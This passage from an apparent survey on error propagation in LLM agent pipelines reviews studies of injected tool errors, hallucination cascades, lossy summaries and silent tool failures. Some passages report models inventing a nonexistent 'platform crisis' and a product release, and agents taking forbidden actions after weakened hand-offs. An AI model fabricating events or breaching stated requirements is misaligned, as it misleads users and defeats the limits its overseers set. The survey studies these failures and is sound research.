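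Real values of $c$ are hard to obtain. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a deviation was flagged but no response removed it. This doesn't mean the correction rate is zero, because a run in which the correction worked would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Estimating $c$ requires runs with known errors, regardless of whether they succeed.

### One wrong argument in the first call

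In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a single early error to measure its effect. The agents answered questions and carried out requests with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the altered runs, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off. The tool then worked normally and gave the agent a correct result for the altered argument.

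The 1,085 pairs of runs came from seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The altered argument raised the share of failed runs from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

The average combines two very different groups of models. For five models, the increase was between 25 and 36 points. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was close to zero because many of their tool calls never ran and so couldn't spread the wrong argument. Gemini executed no tools in 165 of its 175 altered runs, since it tended to write the call and a made-up final answer together, and the surrounding program then ended the run. GPT-4o-mini often wrote calls that failed validation. Ranking models only by the size of the increase would therefore make the least functional agents appear the most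 robust.

In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call passed validation, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents solved 277 of these tasks without the alteration, but failed 186 of those, about two thirds, with it. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered run, so the 45-point increase describes this group and isn't a clean estimate of the alteration's effect. It is still the better guide to how a wrong value affects a pipeline that otherwise works.

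Across all pairs, 286 tasks went from success to failure. In 157 of them, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Only 47 tasks went from failure to success, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

The measured effect depended heavily on the grading method. Gurram used a program that compared the executed calls and the values in the answer with what the simulator should have returned. When three language models graded the same pairs against short descriptions of the tasks, the increase fell from 22 points to 2.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A grader that doesn't know London's temperature may accept an answer that gives Manchester's instead.

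These results warrant caution because the clean runs failed often and the models are old. The agents saw the tools' names but not the parameters the tools required, which caused many failures that a normal setup would avoid. Rates could be quite different for current models with proper tool descriptions.

### When later agents can answer for themselves

In Gurram's tests, one model handled the whole task. Some pipelines instead pass the work through several models with different roles, so that a later one might catch an earlier one's mistakes. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested such a chain on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and school exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor that could see this answer worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini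 2.5 Pro filled the three roles in eight combinations.

The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79% for Gemini on the code questions to 40.49% for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Barrak concludes that most unrecovered failures begin with the planner, but the rule for assigning blame makes this result likely from the start. Under that rule, a failure is attributed to the executor or the critic only if it spoiled a correct answer. If the planner is wrong and neither of the others corrects the answer, the failure is attributed to the planner, even if both could have caught the error.

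Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired answers at rates between 1.27% and 10.01%, and made correct ones wrong at rates between 0.25% and 1.90%. The repair rates seem very low, but they appear to be shares of all answers rather than of the wrong ones, so the accuracy figures are more informative. In the two combinations with GPT-4o as planner, 213 first answers on the exam questions were wrong. Only 84 final answers were wrong, so the later stages reduced the number of errors by about 60%. When GPT-4o was also the executor and critic, 60 of the 263 final answers were wrong, compared with 24 when Claude was the executor and Gemini was the critic.

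Much of this correction may come from later models solving the problem afresh rather than detecting the error. They saw the question, and Gemini on its own answers 92.4% of the exam questions correctly, so a critic that ignored the earlier answers and solved the problem itself would look like a very good corrector. Solving the problem again is a legitimate way to stop an error, but it only works if the later model has what it needs to answer.

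*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tests a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer produces a short report, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent after the first receives only the text from the agent before it. Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about real filings and altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

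With Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and no other checks, 60.7% of the altered numbers were still in the final report. The share was 92.2% after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer, so most of the drop occurred when the writer condensed the analysis into a few hundred words. Some of the errors probably disappeared because the writer left out the figure, rather than because a model detected the error.

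Singh and Pawar describe the process as a chain of four states, in which a wrong number starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. Each transition has an escape probability $s_k$, and the chance of surviving to the end is the product

$$s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%.$$

These escape probabilities measure how often errors got past number-matching programs, not how often agents overlooked them. They come from a second version of the pipeline, in which a program after each of the first three agents compared the text with reference figures. The first program flagged 75.4% of the altered numbers, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%, and each escape probability is the share that the program did not flag. In this version, 16.2% of the errors survived.

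The product is too low for the same reason that $p^n$ can mislead. Multiplying assumes that each check is as likely to catch errors the previous one missed as any others. If that were true, the three checks together would have flagged 89% of the errors. They flagged 76.9%, hardly more than the first did alone. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to reformatted and rounded values, but a bigger problem seems to be that the later checks mostly flagged errors the first had already found.

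A single check at the end left 58.4% of the errors in place, almost as many as no check. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence for checking early, though the comparison isn't quite even because no agent came after the final check to act on its findings. In a separate test, GPT-4o audited a GPT-4o-mini pipeline without reference figures. It flagged 72.0% of the altered numbers in the researcher's earlier output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's later output.

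### A cascade in which errors seem to fade

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report the opposite trend. They asked for texts on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, and passed each text through two or three models. Every model saw the original request and all the earlier answers. A combination of reference facts and a language model then scored each text for unsupported claims, from 0 to 1. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first:

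$$\mathcal{A}_L = \frac{\mathcal{H}(o_L)}{\mathcal{H}(o_1)},$$

where $\mathcal{H}(o_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th model's text and $L$ is the number of models. A value below 1 means that errors faded along the way.

Over 250 runs of each length, the factor was 0.84 with two models and 0.64 with three. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one text to the next. They classified 54.6% of the transitions as corrections or weakenings of a false claim and 7.3% as amplifications. In another 15.2%, the next model dropped a claim or wrongly corrected one that had been right.

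Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last. GPT-5.3's average score over all its texts is 0.4176, exactly the mean of the two scores for the first position, and Llama's is 0.2724, exactly the score for the third. If so, the scores could fall simply because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 on this measure, whether or not it has earlier texts to correct. Running the models in different orders would separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

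Factual accuracy, however, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three models. A text can lose unsupported claims and still become less accurate if later models also remove true ones or make them vaguer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a longer chain corrects errors, though it does show that later models rewrite much of what they receive.

Even a cleaner version of the experiment would provide little evidence about the supplier code. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis has probably seen thousands of correct ones in training, but it has no such knowledge of whether a particular supplier's code is B8-114 or 88-114. In the two-state chain, $c$ depends less on the number of later steps than on whether any of them has another source for the same fact.

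### Predicting the spread from single agents

Counting errors as present or absent also hides how strongly an agent reacts to them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure this reaction for each agent and use it to predict the effect on the whole system. Their method, REPA, runs the same question with and without an injected error. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output change between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

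Two matrices then describe each agent. $A_v$ gives the change in agent $v$'s input that results from changes in the material it receives, and $M_v$ gives the change in its output that results from the change in its input. For a simple chain of $n$ agents, the predicted change in the final output is

$$\hat{y} = M_n A_n \cdots M_2 A_2\, M_1 A_1\, z,$$

where $z$ is the size of the original error on each score. If there were only one score, this would be a product of ordinary numbers, with values below 1 for agents that dampen errors and above 1 for agents that amplify them. The matrices also allow one kind of error to turn into another, and for branching workflows REPA adds up the contributions of all the paths.

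Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote and a debate. They compared the predicted and measured strength of the error's spread under each condition. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, averaged 0.84. A regression from the original error to the final change, without the steps in between, reached 0.47.

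REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the changes, with a mean absolute error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. It is therefore better suited to comparing two designs than to forecasting a failure rate. The scores also come from a language model, and Yu and colleagues' agreement check on that model doesn't cover the measurements behind these predictions.

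The same experiments also measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on REPA. When all agents that read the shared input received the same factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The drop also depended on how the agents were connected. With the 14-billion-parameter model and a shared error, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop.

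A misread document that feeds the whole pipeline is much closer to the shared case, so extra agents would probably help as little as extra votes did on the Treasury questions.

### Mistakes that make new mistakes likelier

Besides passing wrong values to later steps, a model's mistakes can make it worse at steps that don't use those values. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they built a simple task to isolate it. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

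The study counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This separates new mistakes from inherited ones. If a model's total is 10 too high after turn 5 and it adds correctly from then on, its later turns all count as correct even though each total is still 10 too high.

Sinha and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. Either the conversation's growing length or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors.

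Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were less affected by length alone. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so wrong sums in the history make more wrong sums likely.

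Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than to continue the pattern, and the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Showing only the most recent turns helped models that don't reason first. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

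It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. Their criteria included endless loops and plans built on earlier misjudgments, both of which can have other causes, and they acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether each step in such tasks is correct.

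There appears to be no direct replication on the leading models of 2026. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the result, but its own comparison uses the same range of Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The closest recent evidence is the 11- to 14-fold increase after a wrong step, but it comes from realistic tasks, where the effects of inherited errors, new mistakes and task difficulty are not separated. Inherited values may well be the greater danger to the many current agents that reason before they act, but nobody has shown this with an experiment like the one on running totals.

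### When an error grows, shrinks or does no harm

What happens to an inherited error depends largely on the operation that uses it. For a calculation $f(x)$, a small relative error in $x$ changes the result by that error multiplied by

$$\kappa = \left|\frac{x\, f'(x)}{f(x)}\right|.$$

Converting euros into yen has $\kappa = 1$, so a total that is 1% too high stays 1% too high. Adding the figure to others makes the relative error smaller. Subtracting can make it much larger, as in the question about the State Department's appropriations, where $\kappa$ was about 327.

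Steps that don't calculate behave differently:

| What the next step does with a wrong value | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Compares it with a limit | None, unless the right and wrong values lie on different sides of the limit |
| Uses it to look up a record | A completely different record, or none, however small the error |
| Copies it into several other steps | Several wrong results that agree with one another |
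| Replaces it with a value from another source | The error disappears, perhaps without anyone noticing it |
| Never uses it | None |

If an agent misreads an invoice total of €4,200 as €4,800, the error does not affect a rule that requires approval above €5,000, but it leads the agent to overpay by €600 when it pays the invoice. Whether an error causes harm depends on how each step uses the value, so a wrong value that has caused no trouble for ten steps can still cause some at the eleventh.

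Whether a lookup exposes a misread code depends largely on what share of the possible codes are in use. If the register had contained no supplier 88-114, the lookup would have returned nothing, and the run would have produced an obvious error one step after the misreading. In a register that uses only one in a thousand possible codes, a random misreading would nearly always return nothing. In one that uses half of them, about half of random misreadings would return another real company.

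## How an error changes form and loses its link to the source

An error message describes the problem at the step that produced the message, which is why the one in the supplier run mentioned only the currency. A step that can process its input produces no error message, even when the input is wrong, so a failure often becomes visible only at a later step, where the data looks nothing like the data that was originally wrong.

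Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, found a similar pattern in 158 bugs from agents that work with images, sound and other non-text input. The agent tended to crash if the component that observes the environment returned nothing or a file in the wrong format. If the component returned something readable but wrong, such as an outdated view of a screen, the agent tended to carry on and do the wrong thing. Each kind had only six to ten bugs, so the pattern is rough, but it suggests that readable but wrong data can travel much further than unusable data, which stops a run near the source.

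Error handling that responds only to the final message can therefore treat the wrong step. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and concluded that existing methods fail to trace execution failures back to the reasoning that caused them.

### Wrong records, short lists and empty fields

At the lookup, the error changed from one wrong character in the supplier code to a complete, genuine record of the wrong company. Proofreading that record won't reveal the error, because nothing in it is misspelled. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a production system in which a correctly copied number could still retrieve the wrong record. The system numbered documents and scans separately, but its tools returned the numbers without saying which kind they were. If an agent used a document's number to request a scan, the API returned the success code 200 and an unrelated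 scan. In one incident, an agent cited a document number as a scan number, creating a reference that looked valid but pointed to the wrong item.

An agent that counts a truncated list can report the wrong total with confidence. If a search returns 10 of 400 matches, for example, the agent counts 10. The same system's search tool returned at most 10 results, and the code that turned them into text never received the total number of matches, so it couldn't report that any were missing.

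Truncation can also remove some fields and keep others. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results in a deployed agent program, which had cut 3,827 of them, about a third, to their first 6,000 characters. Every cut result became broken data. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

Agents can repair a cut more easily when a notice marks it. *TurnCost* (2026) found 518 marked cuts in 600 runs of coding agents. When the notice suggested a way to narrow the search, the agent narrowed it in its next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice made no suggestion. Only 50 cuts had a notice without a suggestion, and they may have followed different kinds of commands from the rest, so the wording might not explain the whole gap.

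A missing field can become a default value. *LLMAP* (2025), a route planner, replaces malformed model output with default settings, including weights of 0.5 each for quality and distance and an empty list of places to visit. This keeps the program running, but later steps can't distinguish a user who wants equal weights from a request that the model failed to parse.

Replacing a missing value with zero is sometimes correct. In a database task from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a query for revenue returned null because no sales matched, and the expected answer was 0. If the sales data had failed to load, the same replacement would have falsely shown a quarter with no revenue. *DAAF* (2026) tested this kind of replacement in a program that detects agent failures. Treating unavailable signals as zeros lowered the program's score on a balanced test set from 73.9 to 48.0, where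 50 is chance, while filling the gaps with an average did not lower it.

An agent can also turn an empty result into a claim about the world. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 runs ended with an API response of zero rows. In 41% of these runs, the agent wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and in 12% it invented a figure. Eleven agents tried another search term first, but none succeeded. One tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the term the API accepted was "it". The empty response did not indicate that the search term was the problem.

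### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Most of these examples cover a single change. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows errors that change form several times in a personal assistant that one person runs on a Mac and uses through WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs and can call models from eight providers. Wu analyzed 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026. Each reached production, continued for a time while all automated checks passed, and ended with a full written analysis.

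| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | Invalid characters crashed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | 67 checks ran empty code and passed for months |
| Invention from polluted context | 4 | A model turned error messages into industry news |
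| Skipped operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the operating system blocked a backup because the program lacked permission to access the disk. The diagnostic tools lacked permission too, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as "normal/empty", treating missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log.

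People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's messages. Automated tests discovered almost none, partly because the sample includes only silent incidents, which excludes any bug that a test caught. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing. Wu and the AI model Claude ran the system and classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude drafted the paper. The study is therefore better evidence of how such failures work than of how common they are.

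### How a used-up quota became "HTTP 502"

Two days in a row, the assistant's evening digest failed with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had stopped working, and a circuit breaker (a switch that stops calls to a failing service) had redirected requests to a fallback provider. But jobs earlier in the day had used up the fallback's free quota.

| Component | What it did with the error | What was left |
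|---|---|---|
| Fallback provider | Refused the request and gave the reason in the response body | The true cause |
| Adapter | Wrapped the response in a 502 error | A general code, with the cause still in the body |
| Proxy | Passed on the short error text without reading the body | The general code |
| Digest job | Reduced the error to a code and its standard phrase | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

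Code 502 means that an intermediate server received an invalid response from the server behind it. Someone who sees it might restart a server or check the network, but neither would restore the quota. Each component's simplification of the error seems reasonable on its own, but together they removed the information needed to trace the error to the quota.

Preserving the response body would have helped a lot because it would have identified the quota, but it probably wouldn't have shown which jobs had used the quota up or why the main provider had failed. The digest job was not at fault, and its only connection to those other jobs may have been a shared account.

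### When the next model explains the error

Wu points out that the recipient of an error message in an agent system is often another model, which can easily make things up when the error has lost detail. A model that receives a message about a used-up quota can report that cause, but "Bad Gateway" doesn't identify the cause, so a model instructed to write a digest may invent a plausible explanation.

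The quota failure ended in an alert, but another incident went further. A nightly job asked models to summarize about 290 notes and then find themes across the summaries. The error passed through five steps:

1. Text from a website contained a malformed character, which made the program stop partway through writing a request.
2. The adapter rejected the incomplete request with HTTP error 400.
3. A logging function printed this error to the output channel that the next program read as data.
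4. That program stored lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the summaries belonged.
5. The model that looked for themes wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a website for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user.

No such crisis existed. The article didn't mention JSON or a malformed character, so a reader who doubted it would have checked the news about Hugging Face rather than the program's text encoding. The most important fix was to send the log messages to a different channel.

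Models can invent events in this way even when their input is accurate. In another incident, the model received a genuine list of papers relevant to the user's project, without being told why. It concluded that the project must have shipped, and it announced a release that had never happened. The assistant ran mainly on Qwen3-class models, and another model might have reported that its input was broken. Four incidents are too few to show how often models do either.

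### A silent failure can involve the whole chain

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A request passes from the agent to a wrapper (the code that presents a database as a tool), then to the database's API and then to the database, and the answer returns the same way. The paper counts a limitation as a silent failure only if neither the agent nor the user is told about it.

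The study covered 15 biological databases. One AI agent compared documentation and code to propose possible failures, and another, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, carried out the test requests. Two authors checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 cases.

In the genetic database ClinVar, for example, the API reports which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this field. The agent can then read every submission and still not know which ones count. In ChIP-Atlas, the loss occurred at the agent. The database expresses statistical significance as

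$$\text{score} = -10 \log_{10} q,$$

so a score of 500 means $q = 10^{-50}$. The agent read it as a raw count of 500.

Singh and colleagues conclude that silent failure belongs to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. This is partly true by definition, because a limit on results only becomes a silent failure if no later component reports it. But their classification also shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to one component. They classify a 1,000-row cap in the protein-structure database EMDB as a wrapper failure, but their description places the cap in the API.

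The researchers designed the tests around suspected problems and chose databases that had such problems, so the 91 failures don't imply that 46% of ordinary requests fail. The agent's small share of the failures may also reflect the focus on documentation and interfaces.

### What summaries leave out

Even if a tool returns its full output, a summary can leave out the uncertainty in it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses "confidence laundering" for cases in which a later model receives a polished answer without the uncertainty behind it. Suppose an OCR program reports that the first character of a supplier code is either an 8 or a B. If the next model passes on only "supplier code 88-114", it presents a tentative reading as fact.

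A confidence score is a poor substitute for a list of the alternatives. *LProp* (2026) argues that a score alone doesn't give later steps enough to revise a judgment. For example, "70% confident" doesn't identify B8-114 as a value to try. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) offers some indirect support. Messages from an earlier model shifted later judgments by 0.097 on the study's scale, compared with 0.067 when the message contained only the written reasons and 0.021 when it contained only the numbers. The later models also partly returned to their own evidence, which limits the damage when they have such evidence.

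Long runs add another kind of summary through compaction, the shortening of a conversation that has outgrown the context window. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the resulting problem as

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2,$$

where $C$ is the compaction and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two different histories. One history might contain a clear scan of 88-114, and the other a faint scan of B8-114 that OCR misread. If both produce the summary "supplier code 88-114", no model can tell from the summary alone which history it came from.

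Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how often summaries contain statements without a source. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each, and checked 26,881 summary entries against the tool outputs and earlier summaries. They found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, compared with 67.7% of open to-do items. These shares are upper limits, because the model that judged the entries tended to miss genuine sources.

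In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Of 35 failed runs, 29 followed a particular summary entry. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and 3 contradicted an output.

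However, entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for entries without one, so having a source is only weak evidence that an entry is true. The code 88-114 would count as supported because it appears in the OCR output. A link to the source shows where to look, but someone still has to check the page.

### Hand-offs and memories without a source

Hand-offs between agents can weaken a finding even when they still mention it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In one example, a reviewer correctly noted that a document needed security approval before anyone could send it. The hand-off then described the approval as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. After several rounds of compression, the hand-off no longer presented the requirement as mandatory in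 97.2% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%.

These rates come from hand-offs designed to put the requirement under pressure, and the acting agent had instructions to treat the hand-off as authoritative. In the more informative repair test, agents given 64 damaged hand-offs, each tried in two setups, chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. After the researchers restored the full description of the requirement, the rate fell to zero. The agents could follow the requirement, but the damaged hand-offs had not presented it as something they had to follow.

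Long-term memory can keep a statement but lose its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that contained the same claim from different sources. The stored memory may be "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user or an outside report said so. This loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, but on average the systems stored 17.8% of the unauthorized claims as if they had a better source, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and didn't store the rest.

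Models can shorten a claim without losing who said it or how uncertain it was. In a version of the test that required models to keep the claim, they gave it too much authority in 55.8% of cases. When the instructions also told them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims.

### When someone can still trace the error

These studies show several ways to lose the link between a value and its origin, but none estimates how many pipelines lose it. A recorded link isn't always necessary to trace an error. Wu reconstructed the invented platform crisis even though the message to the user didn't mention the original error. A recorded link mainly reduces the searching needed. Without one, someone looking for the source of ¥714,000 in the supplier run wouldn't find that number anywhere before the currency conversion, and would have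 to work out which amount it came from.

Tracing an error to its source also requires keeping the original. A misread supplier code can still be traced if the pipeline keeps the scan, and a page image of the delivery contract still shows which terms were crossed out. For truncated results, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends limiting what the model sees but keeping the full output available. *ProgramDistill* (2026) does this by showing the first 20,000 characters and storing the rest in sections that the agent can open.

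Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that surviving files can make up for much of what compaction removes. On long research and programming tasks, starting compaction earlier made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, probably because the agents could reread their own files. Instructions that existed only in the conversation fared worse. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

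Keeping the whole history doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but scores didn't improve. The tasks didn't ask the agent to trace an error, so the file might still have helped someone investigate a failure.

Some evidence also expires. A database may have changed by the time someone repeats a query, so the answer can differ from the one the agent received. In the quota incident, the same request would have succeeded once the quota reset. After that, the best evidence of the cause would have been the fallback provider's response body, if a component had saved it.

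## Whether agents notice wrong data that comes without an error message

Unlike someone investigating a failed run, an agent in the middle of a run may not know that anything has gone wrong, because a silent error looks like any other result.

### A rigged calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues tested five models that were current in 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5) on 300 short arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave the models the output of a calculator rigged to return a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator.

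Models recovered much of the lost accuracy when given a short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output. When the models also reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had less room to improve and gained 2 or 3 points.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each output, with 300 correct outputs mixed in. The larger models caught most of the wrong results, even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Smaller models that had read a warning also began to reject correct results. How often a model rejected a wrong number depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. Models may therefore miss errors in scanned documents, where a misreading often changes a single digit.

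### Loud and silent faults in longer tasks

The calculator test presented one result at a time, while Kraishan tested whether agents notice a problem partway through longer jobs. The test used 24 tasks from a public benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and car controls. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two variants of Qwen3.

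Each model ran each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. Three faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a call rejected because a parameter had been renamed. The fourth changed the result without an error message. Extra runs with a different prompt brought the total to 1,920. Kraishan removed the runs in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694. A language model that didn't know which fault was present read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 86% of the cases they both judged.

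| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| All loud errors | 91.3% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the loud errors at nearly the same rate, even though those errors call for different responses, so they seem to react to the error message itself. The rate for silent errors is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.7% to 71.2%.

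It probably also flatters the agents. Suppose they would have raised a problem in 26.8% of the silent-error trials anyway, for unrelated reasons. The wrong value would then explain the reaction in only

$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 44\%$$

of the remaining trials. On the other hand, some altered values may have been impossible to spot. A share price that is 20% too high can look perfectly normal.

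### Reasoning, reminders and repeated calls

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts across 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and too small to be conclusive for DeepSeek. The study compared only three pairs of models, too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models.

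The test can also undercount noticing, because an agent that notices a wrong value but doesn't mention it counts as not having noticed. A reasoning model may work through more of its doubts before it writes a message, so part of the gap could be a difference in what the models mention rather than in what they notice.

Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' prompt asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this didn't significantly improve detection for either model. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, and for silent errors alone it fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. The reminder may have helped less than the calculator disclaimer because these agents had to catch the anomaly while carrying out a plan. But the wording also differed, since the reminder didn't warn that the tool could be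 wrong, as the disclaimer had.

After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, with the highest rate for silent errors. They repeated a call with identical arguments in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials. Kraishan interprets most of the consecutive calls as retries with changed arguments. There is no matching figure for trials without faults, so some could be ordinary work, such as opening several files one after another.

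### An unharmed system and a wrong report

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a clean run by the same model. By this measure, silent errors appeared to do little harm. After a silent error, 60.4% of runs recovered, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%.

The measure compares end states, so it misses most of the harm from a fault that changed only what the agent read. If the agent asks for an account balance and receives a figure that is 40% too high, the account is still correct. The agent may tell the user the wrong balance and still pass the test, because nothing in the system changes unless the agent acts on the number, for example by buying shares with money the account doesn't hold.

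Agents that noticed a problem recovered in 55.6% of trials, and those that didn't recovered in 55.7%. This comparison is weak evidence about whether noticing helps, because silent errors are both the hardest faults to notice and among the least likely to change the end state, which hides any benefit. When Kraishan compared trials with the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with better recovery, although the association weakened after also accounting for the model.

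### What an agent can compare a value with

To notice that a plausible value is wrong, an agent needs something to compare it with, such as its own expectation, information that contradicts it, or a second source. In the supplier run, the agent had no reason to expect B8-114 rather than 88-114. But the company name on the invoice would have contradicted the register entry, and the agent could have checked the code against the scan.

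#### An expectation

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by inserting false content into the output of three tools. The models often had good reason to expect a different result. The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the final answer. The override rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

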